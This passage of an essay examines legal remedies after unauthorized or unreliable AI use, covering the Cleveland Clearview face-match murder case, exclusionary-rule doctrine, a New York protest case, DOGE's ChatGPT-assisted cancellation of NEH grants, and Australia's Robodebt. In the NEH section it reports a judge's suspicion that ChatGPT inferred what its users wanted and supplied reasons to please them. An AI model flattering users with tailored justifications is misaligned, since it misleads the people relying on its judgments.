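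Other tools look for the training data behind a particular output. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches trillions of words of training text for passages that match a language model's answer word for word. It works for the OLMo models because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, kept and published all the training data. A match doesn't prove that the model got its answer from that passage, and the tool can't find sources that the model has paraphrased. For a model like Claude or Grok, only the developer could run such a search.

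Content credentials are signed statements, stored inside a picture or video file, of how the file was made. The camera or AI system adds the statement, and editing programs can add further entries. Changing the statement breaks the signature, but anyone can remove the whole statement, for example by taking a screenshot. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight social media platforms, and only one gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real. The credentials may have survived in more of the files, since the test only covered what platforms show, but the result is still poor for a system that depends on people seeing the label. Credentials also don't help with the billions of older pictures that never had any.

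Companies can avoid the need for a recall by checking data before they train on it. Amazon told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that in 2025 it had found 1,098,047 instances of possible child abuse material in data for its AI models and had removed them all before training. It also reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. However, Amazon did not disclose where the material came from, and Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes an official who called the reports "inactionable" for that reason. Amazon's models may be free of the pictures, but the police can't use the reports to find the children or get the originals taken down without knowing the source.

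## A Cleveland murder case and the law of tainted evidence

Deleting a face recognition model does not undo a search that police have already carried out because of a match. American criminal courts have a different remedy, the exclusionary rule, which bars prosecutors from using evidence that police obtained by violating the Constitution, usually the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court adopted the rule in 1914, so judges have had more than a century to decide how far the effects of a violation extend.

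The Fourth Amendment also requires probable cause for a search warrant, meaning a fair probability that officers will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. In *State v. Tolbert*, the courts have to decide whether Cleveland police had probable cause to search a man's home, given that the detective who applied for the warrant did not mention a face recognition search.

### How police found Tolbert

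On the evening of February 14, 2024, street cameras recorded a man in dark Adidas clothes following Blake Story down East 152nd Street and shooting him. Story is thought to have walked home, where paramedics found him dead the next day. According to the appeals court's opinion in *State v. Tolbert*, the gunman had stepped into the driveway of number 403 to let Story pass, and ran back towards that area after the shooting. Detectives kept watching the area on live cameras.

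Six days later the police saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the area of the building and go to a store. They sent stills from the store's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, where law enforcement agencies share intelligence. The center ran them through Clearview AI, which compares a face with more than 70 billion images collected from the internet. The search returned at least eight photos of several people, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The center described one of them, Qeyeon Tolbert, as a "likely match" because of his booking photo. The police then learned that he was on parole and, by their account, living in apartment 1 at number 403.

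A disclaimer on every page of the Clearview report stated that the results were only investigative leads, that officers had to verify them independently, and that nobody could use them as evidence in court or in "any court filing". The detective's affidavit did not mention the disclaimer, Clearview or face recognition. In paragraph 20 he swore that, "utilizing the Fusion center", police had "received an identification" of the suspect.

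A judge signed the warrant the same day. Officers found a 9 mm pistol, a black Adidas jumpsuit and several phones in the apartment. They arrested Tolbert, who made statements to them. A grand jury indicted him on 13 counts, including aggravated murder.

The police were allowed to use Clearview to generate leads, but the detective used it for an unauthorized purpose by presenting a lead to a judge as an identification.

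### Two suppression orders and two appeals

The prosecutor eventually disclosed the face recognition search to the defense, according to the ACLU. Tolbert's lawyer, Brian Fallon, discovered the disclaimer when the prosecutor's office gave him the results, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*. In *Defendant Tolbert's Motion to Suppress Search Warrant and All Evidence Collected*, Fallon (2024) asked the court to exclude all evidence from the apartment. Judge Richard McMonagle excluded it on January 9, 2025. He compared the match to an anonymous informant's tip, Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports.

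The state appealed five days later. Prosecutors said that without the gun and the other evidence, they had no reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the case (The Record's *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*).

McMonagle had explained his decision in a few spoken sentences. In February the appeals court declined to make him issue findings of fact, according to *Court Won't Require Judge To Explain Ruling Excluding AI-Obtained Evidence* (Mealey's, 2025). On September 25 the appeals court reversed his order because the order lacked the findings the law requires. It sent the case back without holding that the warrant was valid. The trial court was to decide whether the detective had made false statements knowingly or recklessly, and whether the affidavit would have been sufficient without them.

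The trial court has since suppressed the evidence again, and the state has appealed again. The ACLU and three other organizations filed their brief supporting Tolbert in April 2026. As of early December, the appeals court does not appear to have ruled, so almost three years after the killing it is still uncertain whether a jury will see the gun.

According to the ACLU, the trial court's second order held that a warrant application is a "court filing", so Clearview's disclaimer ruled out using the match in one. This seems a weaker reason for suppression than the detective's description of the match, which misled the judge. Judges regularly issue warrants based on hearsay and other information that would be inadmissible at trial, and a software company's terms can't change that.

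### Recomputing the warrant

The appeals court told the trial court to apply the test from *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision. The defendant has to prove that the officer included a false statement in the affidavit knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. If the defendant proves this, the court sets the false material aside and decides whether the rest establishes probable cause. If it doesn't, the warrant is void and the court excludes the evidence from the search. An omission counts as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or recklessly ignored the risk of doing so. In that case, the court adds the missing facts before it reassesses the affidavit.

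Both this test and the retraining standard recompute a result without the tainted input. The legal test is much easier to apply, since a judge can cross out a paragraph, but it is also more lenient. The remaining paragraphs only have to be enough to justify the warrant, so it can stand even if the false paragraph is what persuaded the judge to sign.

Without paragraph 20, the affidavit still described a gunman running towards 403 East 152nd Street and a similar-looking man who left and reentered the building by its front entrance six days later. It did not connect either man to apartment 1. The building has three floors and several apartments, and the ACLU cites an Ohio ruling that a warrant for a whole building is generally void if the police have grounds to search only part of it.

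The state answers that the front door leads only to apartment 1. A police report from the day after the warrant supports this, but the detective had not mentioned it in the affidavit. The ACLU therefore objects that the omitted fact can't help the state. Courts normally judge a warrant by what the police told the judge who issued it. When a court reassesses a warrant application, it therefore adds omitted facts that would have weakened the application, but not those that would have strengthened it.

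One of the remaining paragraphs seems to have come from a different case. In it, the detective swore that evidence might still be in the apartment, citing interviews conducted after police sealed the premises on November 13, 2022, which was 15 months before the killing.

Much may depend on whether the court strikes paragraph 20 or corrects it. In an honest version, the detective would have explained that the software returned photos of several people, that the fusion center considered Tolbert a likely match, and that this was only a lead. He could then have added that Tolbert was on parole in the building the police were watching.

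The address would have been better evidence than the match. Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, has about 1.2 million residents. If 20 of them lived at number 403, a resident chosen at random would have about a 1 in 60,000 chance of living there. Even if the software had offered five random residents and someone had picked Tolbert because of his address, the chance that any of the five lived there would still be about 1 in 12,000. The ACLU argues that an honest application would have lacked probable cause, but a coincidence this unlikely makes that doubtful.

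The calculation assumes that the police had the right address. Tolbert's lawyers argued at the first hearing that the state's law enforcement database did not list him at the apartment. They also said that the suspect had gone in and out of a different building, number 363, on the night of the killing, and that the detective had not disclosed this. And the address only helps show that Tolbert was the man in the store. To connect that man with the gunman, the police relied on his build, hair, clothing and walk.

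The court may not need to make this calculation, because Ohio has a stricter rule for officers who present their own inferences as facts. In *State v. Castagnola*, a 2015 case, a detective had a recording of a suspect who talked about looking up someone's address in court records. The detective inferred that he had done so online, stated this as a fact, and got a warrant for his computer. The Ohio Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not use what police found there. Courts now consider how relevant a hidden inference was to probable cause and how complicated the reasoning behind it was. As the ACLU reads the decision, if the inference was significant and the officer hid it intentionally or with conscious indifference, the court must suppress the evidence without making that calculation. If the officer was merely negligent, the court replaces the inference with the underlying facts and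 reassesses the affidavit.

Under that rule, the state could lose the gun as evidence even if an honest affidavit would have justified the same search, which is a serious consequence in a murder case. But under *Franks* alone, an officer who already had enough evidence would risk very little by lying about the rest.

### Evidence that police find because of other evidence

If a court excludes the pistol, prosecutors might still want to use what police learned from it, such as the name of the person who sold it. The Supreme Court considered such derivative evidence in *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920). Federal agents had taken a company's papers without a warrant. A court ordered the papers returned, but the government had copied them and used what it learned to subpoena the originals. The government was like a company that deletes photos but keeps the model trained on them.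 The Supreme Court did not allow the subpoena. Justice Holmes wrote that unlawfully obtained evidence "shall not be used at all", but that the government could still prove the same facts if it learned them from an independent source.

*Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) applied this to a chain of people. Federal agents broke into a laundry in San Francisco and followed its owner, James Wah Toy, into his bedroom. Toy told them about a man who sold heroin, and they got heroin from him. The Court excluded both Toy's statements and the heroin from the case against Toy. Another defendant, Wong Sun, was also unlawfully arrested, but the authorities released him, and he came back voluntarily several days later to make a statement. The Court allowed this statement because its connection with the arrest had become so weak. It also let prosecutors use the heroin against Wong Sun, since seizing it had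 not violated his rights.

A face recognition lead can start a similar chain of events. Suppose police search Tolbert's apartment unlawfully and find messages on his phone that incriminate a friend. Tolbert can ask the court to exclude the messages from his own trial, but the friend usually can't get them excluded from his.

Prosecutors have several ways to keep derivative evidence from being excluded. One is to show that it came from an independent source, and the leading case is *Murray v. United States* (1988). Federal agents illegally entered a Boston warehouse and saw bales of marijuana. They left, applied for a warrant without mentioning what they had seen, and came back. The Supreme Court held that the evidence was admissible if the illegal entry had neither prompted the agents to seek the warrant nor influenced the judge's decision to issue it.

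Omitting unlawfully obtained information from a warrant application can therefore be right. The Cleveland detective, however, used the information and omitted its source.

A Minnesota burglary case shows how an independent source can allow a prosecution to continue without face recognition evidence. During the unrest after the police murder of George Floyd, a camera recorded a man carrying a television out of a clinic. An analyst ran his picture through software that returned 20 booking photos, and she picked out Gerald Archambault. In 2024 a judge suppressed the face recognition evidence because the technology did not produce reliable results. But someone had separately given police a tip that named Archambault, and the judge held that this was enough for the case to continue. The order is attached to the ACLU's brief.

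A tip is a convincing independent source if the person recognized the man without knowing about the match, which is plausible because the police had circulated his picture to the public. A tip from an officer who had already seen the match would be much less convincing. The analyst in that case did not keep the software's results, so nobody could later check the other 19 photos she could have chosen.

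Prosecutors can also argue that police would have found the evidence anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective had unlawfully persuaded a murder suspect to reveal where he had left a child's body. About 200 volunteers were already searching the area and approaching the place. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence because the state had shown that the searchers would probably have found the body in much the same condition.

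The best argument for inevitable discovery in Tolbert's case is that detectives were already watching the building and saw him use the front door. They could have found out which apartment it led to and applied for a warrant without learning his name. But a court should require evidence that they *would* have done this, because almost any search could survive if police only had to show that they could have found a lawful way. The Record reports that police did not identify Tolbert without the software. Ohio's courts do apply the doctrine to homes, however. In December 2026 the state's Supreme Court ruled that police would inevitably have discovered drugs in a suspected dealer's residence, according to Court News Ohio's *Court Finds Police Would Have Inevitably Discovered Drugs Used to Convict Trafficker* (2026).

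The argument that helped Wong Sun's prosecutors is called attenuation. In *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), the Supreme Court said that courts weighing it should consider how much time has passed since the violation, what has happened in between, and how deliberate or flagrant the violation was. Police had arrested Brown without probable cause, read him his rights, and obtained a confession within two hours. The Court held that reading him his rights did not by itself break the connection between the arrest and the confession. A man arrested solely because of a face match who confesses the same afternoon should therefore have a good chance of getting the confession excluded.

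An outstanding warrant can make evidence from an unlawful stop admissible. In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an officer stopped a man without sufficient grounds, discovered an outstanding warrant for a traffic violation, arrested him on it and found drugs. The Court admitted the drugs, mainly because the warrant existed before the stop and had nothing to do with it. Police who stop people on weak face matches could benefit from this decision whenever the person is wanted for something else, unless a court decides that they are doing it systematically.

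Courts may also admit evidence if the police acted in good faith. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man on a warrant that a neighboring county had withdrawn five months earlier but had not removed from its computer records. They found drugs and a pistol. The Supreme Court admitted both, because excluding evidence over an isolated, negligent error would do too little to deter misconduct. If the fusion center had mistakenly told the detective that it had positively identified Tolbert, and he had believed it, the state could make a similar argument. But as Fallon pointed out, the good-faith exception does not apply when the officer who swore the affidavit knowingly or recklessly included a falsehood.

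These exceptions make exclusion a much weaker remedy than Holmes's words suggest. They also give police an incentive to divide the work. If one agency runs the search and passes on only a name, the officer who applies for the warrant may honestly not know how unreliable the identification is.

### A search that broke police rules in New York

The exclusionary rule normally requires a violation of the Constitution, and an unauthorized use of AI may not be one. The Supreme Court held in *Virginia v. Moore* (2008) that police had not violated the Fourth Amendment by arresting a driver whom state law required them to release with a summons. Breaking a department's internal rules is presumably even less likely to violate the Constitution.

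The way Clearview built its database is also unlikely to help a defendant. Regulators in France and Italy have ordered the company to delete photos of people in those countries, but the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A defendant would have to show that the police themselves did something unconstitutional.

This made the remedy uncertain for Zuhdi Ahmed, whom New York police suspected of throwing a rock at a pro-Israel protester at Columbia University in April 2024. The police department prohibits facial recognition searches of images outside its own photo repository, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*. A fire marshal ran the search for detectives instead, using the fire department's access to Clearview (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *USA pro-Palestinian protester arrested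 due to facial recognition tool*, 2025). After the arrest, the marshal emailed the detective, "Good work. Glad you grabbed him."

The investigators also unlawfully obtained Ahmed's driver's license records. Someone digitally altered his photo, and police put it in a lineup, from which a witness identified him. Judge Valentina Morales dismissed the case in June 2025, but her reasons were the prosecution's delays and failure to disclose records, as internetcases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* explains. Prosecutors had not done enough to obtain and hand over records of the face search and the altered photo. Their certificate that they had met their disclosure duties was therefore invalid, and by then they had missed the deadline to be ready for trial.

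Dismissal helped Ahmed more than suppression would have, because it ended the prosecution. But the dismissal depended on New York's disclosure and speedy-trial laws. If prosecutors had promptly handed over everything, he would have had to argue that the search was unconstitutional or that the lineup was unfair. The following month, his former lawyers at the Legal Aid Society (2025) sued the fire department to obtain its contract with Clearview and its face recognition policies.

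New York law generally requires police to seal the records of a dismissed case and destroy or return the defendant's arrest photos and fingerprints. This deletion mandate may remove much from the files, but the marshal and the detective will still know who Ahmed is.

### Witnesses who had already heard the testimony

American law is stricter about tainted evidence when the government has forced someone to testify. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves, but the government can still compel a witness to testify if it grants immunity, which bars prosecutors from using the testimony, or anything derived from it, against that witness. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that if the government later prosecutes the witness, it must prove that all its evidence comes from sources "wholly independent of the compelled testimony", so the defendant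 does not have to trace how the testimony spread.

*United States v. North* (1990) tested this rule. Oliver North was a White House aide involved in secretly selling arms to Iran and sending some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. In July 1987 he testified to Congress under immunity for six days, on national television. The prosecutors sealed the evidence they had already gathered so that they could later prove they had it before he testified, and they avoided news coverage of his testimony.

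A jury convicted North on three counts in 1989, but a federal appeals court set the convictions aside the following year. The prosecutors had avoided North's testimony, but many of their witnesses had been exposed to it, and some had watched or studied it to prepare for their own. The appeals court held that the government was using North's testimony if a witness had relied on it to refresh or reorganize a memory, even if the prosecutors did not know. It ordered the trial judge to examine the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line.

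This was almost impossible, because a witness who remembers a meeting from 1985 and has since heard North describe it may not know which details came from memory and which from North. At a hearing in 1991, the former national security adviser Robert McFarlane said that North's testimony had influenced his own. The prosecution then dropped the case.

New information changes how a person remembers what they already knew, so separating the two is difficult in much the same way as removing a training example from a model's weights. A developer can at least retrain the model from a copy saved before the example was added. The prosecutors' sealed files worked like such a copy for the witness statements they contained, but not for anything a witness said later.

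Face recognition can influence a witness in a similar way. Police often show the witness a set of photos that includes the software's match. The software selects people who resemble the culprit, so even an innocent match is likely to look familiar. Once the witness has chosen that photo, it can replace or blur the memory of the culprit's face. The witness may then testify honestly and confidently but be mistaken.

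Fourth Amendment law gives more reason for optimism about this. In *United States v. Crews* (1980), police had unlawfully detained a teenager and photographed him, and a robbery victim picked out his photo. The trial court excluded that identification and a later one from a lineup, but let the victim identify him at trial. The Supreme Court approved, because she had formed her memory of the robber before the police did anything wrong. That may be reasonable for a witness who saw the robber clearly, as she had, but the reasoning in *North* is more convincing for one who caught only a brief glimpse.

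Courts could apply the burden of proof from *Kastigar* to face searches that police have concealed. The state would have to prove that its evidence did not depend on the search, which seems fair because only the state has the records. Detectives could prepare for this as North's prosecutors did, by filing a dated report of what they know before they run a search. But a strict rule can end a prosecution despite strong evidence of guilt, so it would be easier to justify for deliberate concealment than for every breach of a department's rules.

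### How England weighs the evidence

English judges have more discretion. Under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a judge may exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings so unfair that the court ought not to admit it. The judge considers all the circumstances, including how the police obtained the evidence, but does not have to exclude it just because the law was broken.

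In *R v Khan* (1996), police attached a listening device to a house without any statutory authority and recorded a man discussing heroin smuggling. The House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld the use of the recording. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the police had violated the man's right to privacy but that his trial had still been fair.

An English court would probably admit the pistol from Tolbert's apartment, because a misleading warrant application doesn't make a pistol less reliable as evidence and the defense could still challenge its connection to the killing. The same Act explicitly lets prosecutors use facts that police discovered because of a confession, even if the court excludes the confession itself. Derivative evidence is therefore easier to admit under English law than under *Wong Sun*.

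An English judge, by contrast, doesn't need to find a constitutional violation. The judge could directly consider that New York's detectives used the fire department to get around their own rules, and that someone altered the photo in the lineup. The judge might well exclude that photo, since the alteration affects how far a jury can trust the identification. The English approach fits the variety of unauthorized AI uses better, but it leaves more of their effects in place when the resulting evidence is reliable. It also makes the outcome harder to predict, which may weaken the deterrent.

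### Searches that defendants never hear about

A defendant can't ask a court to exclude the results of a face recognition search without knowing that it took place. The ACLU cites a *Washington Post* investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations involving face recognition, from police departments in 15 states, and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the technology's use. According to *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026), some officers write only that they identified a suspect through "investigative means". Defendants who suspect a search may still be unable to confirm it, because courts have rejected requests for such information as too speculative.

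Police in New Jersey used face recognition to identify Tybear Miles as a suspect in a 2021 killing. In June 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *State v. Miles* that the state must disclose which face recognition tools and materials it used, and how it used them to prosecute him. The court declined to set a rigid checklist but said that such basic information will be the minimum in most cases, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026). EPIC, a privacy organization, had filed a brief in the case.

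According to the court, records of the tool help the defense examine its reliability, and records of how police used it can help challenge a witness's identification or point to another suspect. But Miles already knew about the search in his case. Disclosure also depends on prosecutors finding out what the police did, and they may not know that a detective asked a friend in another agency to run a picture.

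Courts elsewhere can be less demanding. Lesley contrasts *Miles* with the Florida case of Willie Lynch, whom police used face recognition to identify as a suspected drug dealer. They did not tell him about the search, or that the software had given the match only one star for confidence. A Florida appeals court rejected his challenge in 2018 because he had not shown a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the result. This test is another recomputation, but it requires the defendant to show what he would have done with information he did not have at trial.

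Even a successful motion to suppress bars only some uses of the evidence. The Supreme Court held in 1998 that the exclusionary rule does not extend to parole revocation hearings. Tolbert was on parole, so the authorities might be able to send him back to prison over the pistol even if no jury in the murder case ever hears about it.

Detectives also remember what they have learned, and they may later find the same evidence in a way that looks independent. Some do this deliberately, recreating a lawful route to the evidence and hiding the original one, a practice called parallel construction. The first condition in *Murray* is that the unlawful information did not prompt the later search, and a court can enforce that condition only if it learns what prompted the search. Assigning the case to a new detective who has never seen the match would be a better safeguard, but someone would also have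 to remove the match from the file that detective receives.

Exclusion does even less for innocent people, because there may be no evidence to exclude. The ACLU counts at least 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States caused by police relying on incorrect face recognition results. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, and he is now suing for damages. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, and that the detective was not immune from the suit at this stage. Osorio still has to prove that the detective relied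 on the match alone.

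## Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that pays for books, archives, museum exhibits and research. In early April 2025 it ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that President Trump had created that January, had chosen which grants to end, partly by asking ChatGPT about them. Judge Colleen McMahon declared the terminations unlawful on May 7 of the following year in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). The court could cancel the decision itself, whereas excluding evidence only limits how the government can use it.

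### How DOGE chose the grants

Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), "environmental justice" or "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On March 12, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or handled grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and had listed some of the results as "Craziest Grants".

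Fox then looked for more grants to end among those that NEH staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and add an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

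One of the projects was *How the City Became Plastic*, a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programs between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes, but its explanation only summarized the project and ended with the tag "#DEI". It did not otherwise mention diversity, equity or inclusion.

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests what Fox and Cavanaugh were looking for, and had supplied reasons to please them. That is possible, but nobody seems to have tested it. The wording of the question may be enough to explain many of the answers, because most work in the humanities relates "at all" to some group of people, and a 120-character answer has no room to consider how closely.

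Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings to make the final lists. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. On April 1 he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the spreadsheet's explanation showed no DEI component, but he added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox sent the notices from an address outside the NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

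McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon did not accept this, partly because McDonald couldn't explain why some grants had survived. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, most of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel. It cancelled 1,057 of them because they were labelled DEI. It cancelled the rest, roughly 400, because the previous administration had awarded them, so a more accurate DEI classifier would not have prevented those cancellations.

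### Three grounds for the ruling

The government's lawyers argued that the cuts were a lawful way to carry out the president's directives and reduce spending, according to *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026). Judge McMahon ruled that the cuts violated free speech and equal protection rights and that DOGE lacked the authority to make them.

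The First Amendment generally forbids the government to penalize people for their views. McMahon held that the government could not withdraw NEH grants out of dislike for the views it saw in the projects, because the grants support the scholars' own expression. As the government argued, it doesn't have to pay for every kind of speech, and it can choose its own message when it speaks for itself, but neither power allowed it to withdraw these grants for that reason. Congress had not barred DEI projects, and it had told the NEH to support work that reflects the country's diversity, so DOGE was counting against projects something Congress had asked for.

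The terminations also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) quotes the finding that DOGE had used "the mere presence of particular, protected characteristics" to disqualify grants. One of these grants was for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labor during the Holocaust. Fox testified that ChatGPT had classified it correctly, because it was about "marginalized female voices".

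Finally, DOGE had no legal authority to choose which grants to cancel. Congress gave the NEH's chair the power to award grants, normally after hearing from a council of experts, and gave DOGE no role. The government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination between viewpoints. McMahon rejected this, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox described the answers as an intermediary step, but the government could not name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. McMahon added that lawyers who file briefs with invented citations can't blame the AI either.

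None of the three grounds depends on the use of AI. The terminations would have been just as unlawful if Fox had read all the descriptions himself and asked the same question about each. If the NEH's chair had used ChatGPT to find grantees who had not filed their financial reports, that use would not have been unlawful in itself under the ruling. DOGE's use of ChatGPT was unauthorized because DOGE had no right to select the grants by any method.

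McMahon held that it didn't matter whether the labels were correct, which helped the grantees. If they had won only because ChatGPT was inaccurate, DOGE could have written a better prompt and tried again, and the Holocaust documentary might still have lost its grant. Her order covers both the documentary and the plastics history.

### What the order requires

McMahon declared the terminations "without legal effect" and permanently barred the government from enforcing them. The government had to rescind the notices and tell every affected grantee about the ruling in writing. It may not end the grants again on the same or similar grounds, or give the money to others because of the terminations. The ruling has much the same effect as vacatur, though she did not label it that.

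The order doesn't require the government to pay anyone immediately, and it doesn't decide whether anyone has a contractual right to money. Claims of more than $10,000 under a contract with the US government generally belong in the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon could hear this case because the grantees relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's authority, and asked her to cancel a decision. If the NEH reinstates a grant but doesn't pay, the grantee may have to sue again in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can't hear a claim while a lawsuit over the same facts is pending elsewhere, so grantees may have to choose which remedy to pursue first.

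A federal appeals court made a similar distinction in August 2026. It blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but held that agencies can't be forced to pay them out, according to Guillén (2026) in *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*.

In July 2025, McMahon had also put the terminations on hold and stopped the NEH from committing the money to anything else while the case continued. Without that earlier order, there might have been little left to restore. But in May 2026 she wrote that, despite the hold, the terminations remained in effect and the grantees were still without their grants.

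### Since the ruling

The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, called the ruling a "complete victory". A White House spokesperson called it an attempt to reinstate wasteful spending and said the administration expected to be "vindicated", according to Reader Supported News' *The DOGE-ing of the Humanities Is Being Reversed* (2026).

Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026) reports that the agency was offering to reinstate the grants by the end of June. The government appealed the ruling on July 6. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which covers the case through late August, mentions no stay during the appeal.

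On August 5 McMahon ordered that 2.5% of the grant money be withheld in case the plaintiffs' lawyers are later entitled to a share as fees. The lawyers had asked for 15%, but she noted that withholding money left less for the humanities. The order suggests that she expected the rest to reach the grantees. There seems to be no public count of how much the NEH has paid or how many projects have resumed.

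### What reinstatement leaves out

For some grantees, payment would repair most of the damage. William Goldstein was writing a biography of the playwright and AIDS activist Larry Kramer, and had received $50,000 of a $60,000 grant. The last $10,000 was due in July 2025. If it arrives, he will have the full amount, but late.

Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft. The NEH required her to take a year's leave. Her grant year was to begin on May 1, 2025, and would have ended one week before the ruling. The agency can give her new dates, but she can't have the same year back, and her university would have to approve leave at a different time.

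Lee Jasperse lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society because it depended on $30,000 from the NEH. He had given up other major work to take it. Restoring the $30,000 doesn't restore the fellowship unless the society offers it again, and nobody is obliged to offer him the work he gave up.

The ruling also does not reverse the NEH's program closures or staff cuts. McMahon had dismissed the claims about those in July 2025, holding that the plaintiffs could not bring them in her court. In its statement on the ruling, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), another plaintiff, promised to keep pushing for the full restoration of the NEH's staff and programs. It had appealed separately over the closures, and a hearing was set for May 29. Even if it wins, former staff who have found other jobs may not come back.

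A legal victory may do little for an organization that runs out of money while it waits. In a separate Oregon case, a judge held in 2025 that withholding funds from state humanities councils was probably unconstitutional. The head of their federation welcomed the decision but said the councils were still operating without the money, according to WBHM's *Federal judge rules cuts to humanities grants were ‘unlawful’*.

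The ruling also doesn't control whom the NEH funds next. *NEH announces $41M in new grants* (Veltman, 2026) reports that the agency announced $41 million in grants in July 2026, which reflected the administration's interest in subjects such as the country's founding. A scholar of Native American boarding schools may now decide that applying is pointless, and a court can't reinstate a grant that nobody applied for.

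### Australia's Robodebt

Even full repayment can leave serious harm behind. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. It used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. People's benefits depended on their earnings in each two-week period, but the tax office often had only an annual figure. The scheme divided that figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned the same amount in every period.

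Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. She earned nothing while claiming, but the scheme would assume she had earned A$1,000 every two weeks. It would then demand some of her benefits back unless she could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was invalid. It had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It agreed to repay what it had collected and drop the rest. A class action settlement in 2021 added A$112 million, or less than A$300 each if shared equally.

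A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme and reported in 2023. It heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands, and from others who described years of fear and shame over money they had never owed. Cancelling a debt makes it legally void, but it doesn't undo the harm to someone who spent years believing they owed it.

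The inquiry also led to more compensation. Lawyers used its evidence to argue that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The first settlement came before much of that evidence was public, so the amount of compensation seems to have depended partly on which records were released.

### The prompts and spreadsheets

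Records mattered at least as much in the NEH case. The government first presented 27 documents to the court as the complete record of the decision. They didn't show who had chosen the grants or how, and didn't mention ChatGPT. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to search further, and it produced about 3,700 more but withheld another 96. In February she ordered it to hand those over too.

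In July 2025, before the grantees had seen these documents, the judge thought they would probably win on free speech but had not shown that they were likely to win on DOGE's lack of authority. By May 2026 she had the spreadsheets, the emails and the testimony about them, and she ruled for the grantees on both claims. They had also added the equal protection claim by then. The free speech claim might have succeeded without the new records, but the other two would have been much harder to prove.

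Memory would have been a poor substitute for written records. McDonald testified that he had made the final decision, but his own email of April 1 had left it to Fox, and two other NEH officials had told grantees at the time that DOGE ended their awards. Asking ChatGPT again could not have recovered the answers Fox saw in March 2025 either, because OpenAI changes its models and even the same model can answer the same question differently.

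A deletion mandate would have harmed the NEH grantees, because ChatGPT's answers were some of the best evidence they had. A defendant like Tolbert, by contrast, wants the court to exclude the result of an AI search. The answers were still available in a usable form because Fox had put them in a spreadsheet. If he had read them on a screen and typed only a list of grants to cancel, the grantees might never have learned about the prompt.

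### When an AI prompt is a federal record

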